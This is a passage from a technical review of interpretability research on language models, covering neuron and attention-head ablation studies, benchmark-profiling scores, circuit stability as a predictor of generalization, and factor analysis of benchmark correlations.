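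A neuron matters mainly when its activation is extreme. That doesn't make 92% of the neurons dispensable, because a different set is weak on each input. Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest. From short written descriptions, the researchers could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond strongly to a passage, although comparing with random text made this easier. They also ablated neurons, then repaired 73% of the repairable damage by substituting activations simulated from the descriptions.

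These results support the idea that neuron circuits vary between examples because many neurons matter only for particular content, such as mentions of Colorado. They also fit Arora and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which Li and Subramani cite as their reason for using neurons instead of learned features. But capabilities don't necessarily separate along the units that researchers can describe. A capability might consist of thousands of narrow neurons that depend on the same attention heads.

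### Disagreements that remain

Several of the conflicts arise because the studies use different units or measures. The component and neuron results are compatible, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block. The five math heads are also compatible with the hundreds that gating found, since only gating removes most of the backup heads. The two neuron studies may have found effects of different sizes partly because Li and Subramani zeroed a task's own neurons, while Han and colleagues mainly gave a related task's neurons the values they have on an altered prompt.

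Attribution methods disagree even when the unit, model and prompts are identical. Under these conditions, the neuron circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. Both kinds of circuit are necessary for the task and fairly specific to it. This supports the claim that some neurons are task-specific, but leaves open which neurons make up the whole group.

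It is also unclear how much arithmetic depends on language. In Qwen3-8B, grammar circuits recovered a third or more of what arithmetic circuits achieved on sums, but ablating language neurons in larger models hardly affected other domains. The first result comes from measuring how well a circuit's edges reproduce the full model's behavior, while the second comes from measuring what the model loses when neurons are ablated. No study has applied both measures to the same groups in the same model.

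It is also unclear whether math and code use separate attention heads, because Bair and colleagues did not report how the math heads affect code or how the code heads affect math.

### Ablating two groups together

Even complete agreement on specificity would not establish additivity, and neither does the success of the regression that found the five math heads. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses the same kind of regression on 1,152 heads but presents the sum only as a way to rank them, without assuming that they act independently.

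A direct test could use math and reading questions with the same answer format, in an open model that answers about 80% of each type correctly.

1. On half of the questions, find a group *M* for math and a group *R* for reading with the same method. Make them equal in size and remove any members they share.
2. Draw at least twenty random groups *R′* that match *R* in layers and types of unit.
3. On the other half, measure accuracy for the intact model, with *M*, *R* and each *R′* ablated alone, and with *M* ablated together with *R* or with each *R′*.
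4. Replace outputs with their averages over a broad mixture of text, not over math prompts alone.
5. If *M* or *R* alone destroys most of the accuracy, move its outputs only part of the way towards the averages, to leave room for an interaction.

Written with accuracies instead of drops, the interaction term for *M* and *R* is

$$I(M,R) = \text{acc}(M) + \text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(\varnothing) - \text{acc}(M \cup R)$$

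Suppose math accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% without *M*, 76% without *R* and 41% without both. The interaction is 60 + 76 − 80 − 41 = 15 points. Some of this may only reflect that removing both groups does more damage. If accuracy is 77% without a typical *R′* and 54% without both *M* and *R′*, that interaction is 60 + 77 − 80 − 54 = 3 points. The remaining 12 points are specific to *R*. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each interaction is at most about 3 points, so the test could detect an effect of this size. The same procedure with random groups matched to *M* would test reading.

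A researcher should repeat the calculation with the logit of the right answer, because effects can be additive on one measure but not the other. If the interaction also appears in the logits, the researcher should then measure how much *R* contributes directly to math answers before and after ablating *M*. An increase would indicate self-repair. An interaction near zero on both tasks would show that neither group depends noticeably on the other, though both might still depend on the rest of the model.

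The experiment also needs a case where an interaction should appear. A good candidate is the two strongest math heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which tend to attend to different operands of a sum. If each supplies an operand that the model cannot get elsewhere, removing both should reduce performance little more than removing one. If the test cannot detect that interaction, a result of zero for math and reading would be very weak evidence that they don't interact.

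## What a benchmark score shows about a specific capability

Many ablation studies measure a capability by a benchmark score, so any ambiguity in the score carries over to their results. Imagine a benchmark in which 50% of the questions ask for a fact, 30% for a calculation and 20% for several steps of reasoning. Two models take it, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Recall | Arithmetic | Multi-step | Overall |
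|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 35 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model A's total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 45 + 18 + 7 = 70. A model that knows facts but reasons badly can get the same overall score as one that is equally good at everything.

Researchers also cannot tell from a change in the total score alone which capability a group supports. If ablating the group lowers model A's total by 9 points, its arithmetic score may have fallen from 60% to 30%, or its recall score from 90% to 72%.

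Separate scores for each type of question help, but a multi-step question can test more than one capability. Suppose each multi-step question needs a fact and a calculation, and model A fails at these steps as often as it does on the separate fact and calculation questions. It would get 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the multi-step questions right. It gets only 35%, so it must lose the other 19 points to other errors, perhaps in deciding which steps to take.

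### Ten abilities behind ten benchmarks

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the mix of abilities behind a benchmark score by using the model's internals. They adapted ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. For example, the deductive reasoning questions give premises that entail one conclusion, and the contextual recall questions ask for a detail from a short passage. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

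1. For each ability, score every weight θ in the MLP blocks by |∂*L*/∂θ · θ|, where *L* is the model's loss on that ability's questions. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. Set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero.
3. Run the damaged model on ten benchmarks.
4. Calculate the Ability Impact Score (AIS) of ability *a* on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{AIS}_b^a = \frac{P_b - P_b^a}{P_b - P_b^{\text{chance}}}$$

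Here *P<sub>b</sub>* is the intact model's accuracy, *P<sub>b</sub><sup>a</sup>* is its accuracy after the ablation, and *P<sub>b</sub>*<sup>chance</sup> is the accuracy of guessing. If a model falls from 75% to 70% on a four-option test, the AIS is 5/50, or 0.10. The unit is a single weight, which is smaller than a neuron.

The table shows the scores for five of the benchmarks. LogiQA and Logical Deduction are multiple-choice tests of logic.

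| Ability ablated | GSM8K | LogiQA | Logical Deduction | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Commonsense and causal | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| Contextual recall | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.092 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
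| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.045 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that their labels don't reliably show which ones. Performance on GSM8K, a math benchmark, depends more on the weights for long-term knowledge than on those for quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, four other groups of weights matter more than the group for deduction.

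These scores are uncertain because they don't match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer choices, ablating the contextual recall group lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. Those accuracies give an AIS of 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. For the same group on GSM8K, the accuracies give 0.049, and the published score is 0.072.

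### Whether the ability groups are specific

A benchmark's profile means little unless the ten groups serve ten different abilities. Kim and colleagues report neither the overlap between the groups nor the effect of zeroing 1.024% of MLP weights at random. The random control matters for MBPP, where all ten groups have an AIS between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues take these scores as a sign that programming needs almost every ability, but the scores would look much the same if removing any 1% of the MLP weights lowered the model's MBPP score by about a tenth. General damage explains the HumanEval scores less easily, because they range from 0.047 to 0.328.

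The names of the groups may also be wrong. On NQ-Open, the groups for spatial and temporal reasoning have slightly higher scores than the group for long-term knowledge, but factual questions seem unlikely to depend more on spatial reasoning than on stored facts. The groups may instead share many weights, since all ten sets of questions have the same format and favor any weight that helps turn the right option into an answer.

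Kim and colleagues checked the questions by having ten volunteers each label fifty of them, and the volunteers chose the intended ability 92% of the time. But even when a question tests deduction, the weights with the largest gradients on it can do something else. Ablating each group and testing the model on all ten sets of questions would show whether each group is specific to one ability, provided that ablating random groups of the same size did less damage.

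They also argue that the profiles are robust because three models have similar ones. Their measure of similarity is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(p \,\|\, m) + D(q \,\|\, m)\big)$$

where *p* and *q* are two models' profiles for one benchmark, scaled to add up to 1, *m* is their average and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average similarity is 0.64, which they compare with a reference value of 0.5. But 0.5 is not what unrelated profiles would score. Take two models whose ten scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 but in exactly opposite order, so that the most important ability for one is the least important for the other. With logarithms to base 2, which give the measure its range of 0 to 1, their similarity is also 0.64.

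The negative scores are too small to support another conclusion, that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance. Kim and colleagues describe gains from ablation of 1 to 2 percentage points on LogiQA and on WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to. The lowest score on WinoGrande is −0.0016, so the gain is at most 0.08 points, or one question in 1,250. On LogiQA, the largest possible gain is 0.7 points.

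Finally, the method ablates only MLP weights. Kim and colleagues excluded attention weights because including them in the ablation for quantitative reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77% to 9% and made the model's text incoherent. Ablating MLP weights alone lowered accuracy only to 74%. But Bair and colleagues found that removing five attention heads from the same model lowers its GSM8K score by about 40 points. A low AIS for quantitative reasoning therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark requires little of it.

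A right-or-wrong mark does not show where a model went wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes of every hour, and the model has to work out how many minutes she walks in five days. The intact model answers 200. The damaged model multiplies the 480 minutes in a working day by 5, then by 5 again, and answers 12,000. Both multiplications are correct, so the model's mistake was in how it set up the problem, but it counts as a math error on GSM8K.

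### One head behind four multiple-choice scores

A benchmark score can depend as much on the test's format as on its subject. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with four options per question, like MMLU. Bair and colleagues searched for heads specific to each subject. In the two smallest Llama models, they found heads that all three subjects share with MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after they ablated one such head in the first layer of each model.

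| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Without L0H14 | Llama-3.2-1B | Without L0H22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 24.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
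| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

Scores on all four knowledge tests fall to about 25%, the score for guessing, while scores on the other benchmarks hardly change. In the 3B model, ablating a second head in the same layer, L0H16, has almost the same effect, so the model needs both heads.

ARC Challenge is also multiple-choice, but its score stays about the same. Bair and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is the scoring. The usual evaluation software labels the options of MMLU and WMDP with letters and compares the probabilities of the four letters. For ARC, it compares the probabilities of the words in each answer. A head that helps the model connect an answer to its letter would then matter for MMLU and WMDP but not for ARC. Testing MMLU without the letters would show whether this explanation is right.

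If this explanation is right, the ablated models still have the knowledge. A model that knows 60% of the answers but cannot name the right letter scores about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. The AIS does not distinguish these cases either. For L0H14 on MMLU it is 36.7/35.4, or 1.04, which would suggest that MMLU measures only this head's ability. A developer who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge from the 3B model could ablate L0H14, see its WMDP score fall to chance and wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the material. Asking the same questions without answer options would be a better check.

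Another experiment by Bair and colleagues raises a similar problem. They gave Llama-3.1-8B twelve requests for swear words, such as a list for a profanity filter, and counted the swear words in its answers. Ablating a single head, L11H2, cut the count by 82% and lowered scores on the general benchmarks by only 0.2 points. The model may have lost the ability to produce the words, but the count would also fall if it had become more likely to refuse or to replace letters with asterisks. Tests that count what a model does by default measure its abilities and its tendencies together.

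Bair and colleagues found no head like L0H14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the five heads they selected for each WMDP subject lowered the model's score on that subject by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that small models rely on a shared mechanism for the test's format, while heads for specific kinds of knowledge may appear only in larger models. The 8B model could also have the same shared mechanism, with other components that compensate when a head is disabled.

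### Linking skills to modules through datasets

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* describes an attempt to map many skills at once to modules. A module is one weight matrix of an attention layer or MLP block, so a module in an attention layer contains weights from all of that layer's heads. The study covers Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, with about 7 billion parameters each, and links skills to modules in three steps.

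1. ChatGPT 3.5 lists the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. The number of questions in dataset *j* that need skill *i* is *n<sub>ij</sub>*.
2. A pruning program deletes the weights that seem least important for each dataset. Module *k* gets an importance *w<sub>jk</sub>*, which is the share of its weights that survive, multiplied by 1 minus the change in accuracy.
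3. The link between skill *i* and module *k* is the sum over all datasets:

$$\text{link}_{ik} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, w_{jk}$$

An algorithm then groups modules with similar links into communities. Each community has its own mixture of skills, but the resulting groups of skills do not match cognitive functions such as memory, language or social cognition.

To test whether the communities matter, the researchers trained only the modules linked to a set of skills, and separately trained the same number of random modules. The skill-linked modules changed more, but training them gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all modules worked best. The researchers conclude that skills are distributed across interacting modules.

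The links are too indirect to rule out separate groups. If ChatGPT lists "reasoning" and "planning" equally often for every dataset, the formula gives the two skills identical links to all modules, even if the model handles them with different neurons. A whole weight matrix, like an MLP block, is also a coarse unit. In the training experiment, equal gains from random modules don't show that the model already used those modules for the task, because a model can often learn a task by adjusting almost any large set of weights.

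### Whether stable circuits go with correct answers

An ablation study explains a score after the fact. If knowledge of a model's circuits is useful, it should also help predict where the model will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model generalizes well when it uses a similar circuit for all versions of a task. Instead of keeping only the most important edges, Sun gives every edge *e* a value:

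$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

This value is the average change in a performance measure *L* from removing that edge from the model *M*, over inputs *x* with correct answers *y*. The similarity of the circuits for two versions of a task is the correlation between their rankings of the edges by this value. Stability is the average similarity over pairs of versions.

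Sun divided addition into 64 versions by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and compared their circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Grouping versions with a similarity of at least 0.4 puts all 64 in one family. Raising the threshold to 0.6 gives about five families, including one where the first number is longer and one where the second is longer. The order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, but the model tends to do better when the longer number comes first, in some cases by more than 20 points.

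Swapping the numbers thus changes both the circuit and the accuracy, which fits Sun's proposal. But low accuracy could also make the same circuit look different. When a model gets most sums wrong, its outputs are erratic and the estimated importance of each edge is noisier, so the edge rankings will agree less. Comparing only sums that the model gets right would reduce this problem.

A second experiment shows that circuit similarity alone cannot predict accuracy. Sun gave Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, logical expressions such as "not True", with and without parentheses. When "not" is the only operator, parentheses never change the answer, but the model used different circuits for the two forms, and adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%. When an expression contains both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model again used different circuits,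 but its performance did not fall. To predict whether performance will fall when the circuits differ, a researcher has to know when parentheses can change the answer.

Sun also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On questions about sport, this prompting raised both the accuracy and the circuit stability of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For this test, Sun compared circuits across five random parts of one dataset instead of different versions of a task, and acknowledges that this in some sense measures how much the circuit varies between samples. Prompts that contain similar chains of reasoning may produce more consistent estimates of the circuit without making the model's method more general.

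The choice of prompt versions also affects how stable a circuit looks. A circuit can fail to transfer when the wording changes slightly, or even when the order changes. Li and colleagues selected heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that repeat two symbols in a fixed order. They then swapped those heads' outputs between prompts with different counts in another order. On a scale where 1 means the swap reproduces the effect of changing the counts and 0 means it is no better than doing nothing, eight heads scored from −0.84 to 0.89, depending on the two orders.

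### Predicting accuracy from shared circuits

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests a prediction on thirteen models, using arithmetic problems written in digits and in the words of three languages. For each format, the study selected the top 1% of units and measured their overlap with those selected for digits.

| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Mean overlap with digits (Jaccard) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
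|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – | – |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 (*p* = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (*p* = 0.10) |

All three overlaps are well above the 0.005 expected for random sets. Models whose English circuit resembles their circuit for digits tend to do better in English, and the same holds in Spanish. But with only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the English correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.92. The weaker result for Italian may mean little, because most models solve so few Italian problems that their scores can't differ much.

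The correlations don't establish that shared units cause the higher accuracy. A model with more training on English arithmetic could have both a larger overlap and a better score. Poor accuracy could also make the estimated circuit noisier and so reduce the overlap, as with Sun's measure.

The overlap also depends on how many top-ranked neurons are included. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the top-ranked neurons for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As the three sets grow, their overlap first rises and then falls. Chance cannot explain the fall, because larger random sets would overlap more. The most important neurons seem to serve all three formats, while lower-ranked ones are more specific to one. A study that keeps the top 1% of units may therefore report a different degree of sharing from one that keeps the top 0.1%.

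To separate these explanations, an experiment could take a problem that a model gets wrong in English and replace the activations of its digit circuit with their values on the same problem in digits. If the model then answered correctly, the digit circuit would be usable in English and the fault would lie in the steps that feed it. If the answer stayed wrong, the model's answer to the English prompt would probably depend on other units.

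### Predicting which correct answers are fragile

Two models can solve the same problem, one by a general method and the other by a shortcut that fails when the numbers change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to distinguish these cases. Each entry receives a math problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change.

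The organizers plan to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them unpublished, and at least eight models. For each problem, they write a short program that calculates the answer for new inputs. One problem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment, so the program can generate many triangles with known answers. A model counts as fragile if it fails on most of the variants. The organizers leave out unclear cases.

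Two simple classifiers were tested on one model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right half the time. The first used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and was right 58% of the time, plus or minus 7.5 points. The second used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned and was right 69% of the time, plus or minus 10 points. Because the second classifier does better without identifying any circuit, it is a useful baseline for any claim that circuits predict robustness.

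The competition requires entrants to commit to predictions on thirty hidden problems. This avoids a weakness of the studies of stability and overlap, whose researchers knew the models' scores when they interpreted the circuits.

### Scores that rise together across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This correlation is not enough to infer that the benchmarks measure one underlying ability with one mechanism behind it. Psychologists have debated the same inference since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate and proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain the correlation.

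In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that such correlations can arise without a general ability. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose a person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses, and all bonds vary equally between people. If tests *A* and *B* use *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* bonds and have *s* in common, their scores have the correlation

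$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

If there are 100 bonds and each test uses a random 50, two tests share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. Every pair of tests correlates positively. Factor analysis, which explains correlations with a few hidden variables, will therefore find a general factor, even though no single bond or group of bonds produces it.

In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues found groups of 1,769 neurons. Two groups shared about 90 neurons if they came from different domains and about 390 if they came from the same domain. If neurons were Thomson's bonds, benchmark scores would correlate at about 0.05 across domains and 0.22 within one. This comparison is only illustrative, because neurons in different models don't correspond to one another. But benchmark scores usually correlate far more strongly than 0.05, so shared neurons are unlikely to be the main reason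 they correlate.

A more likely reason is that models differ in size, data and training, which affect most capabilities at once. These differences can produce perfect correlations even if every capability has its own group. The next table shows invented accuracies in per cent, where *M* is each model's math group.

| Model | Math | Reading | Math without *M* | Reading without *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
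| Small | 30 | 40 | 3 | 39 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 5 | 59 |
| Large | 70 | 80 | 7 | 79 |

Math and reading have a correlation of 1 across the three models, yet in each model reading hardly depends on *M*.

A factor analysis of benchmark scores can also miss a component that many capabilities depend on. Removing the universal head L1H29 from Llama-3.1-8B ruins its scores on math, code and general questions. But if every model had an equally good head of this kind, the head would contribute nothing to the differences between models that a factor analysis relies on.

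In 2023, Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These factors describe how the models differ, so the comprehension factor is not evidence that any one model has a group of components for comprehension. Similarly, a single general factor would not have shown that all the tasks share a mechanism.

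To learn about mechanisms, a researcher has to vary the components of one model instead of comparing many models. Bair and colleagues' search for math heads does this by ablating random sets of heads. Running the search on both math and code in the same model would estimate how important each head is to each capability. If the heads that matter for math also tend to matter for code, the two capabilities share heads in that model. The two searches should use different random sets, because a single very harmful set could otherwise lower the estimates for both benchmarks and make unrelated heads look shared.
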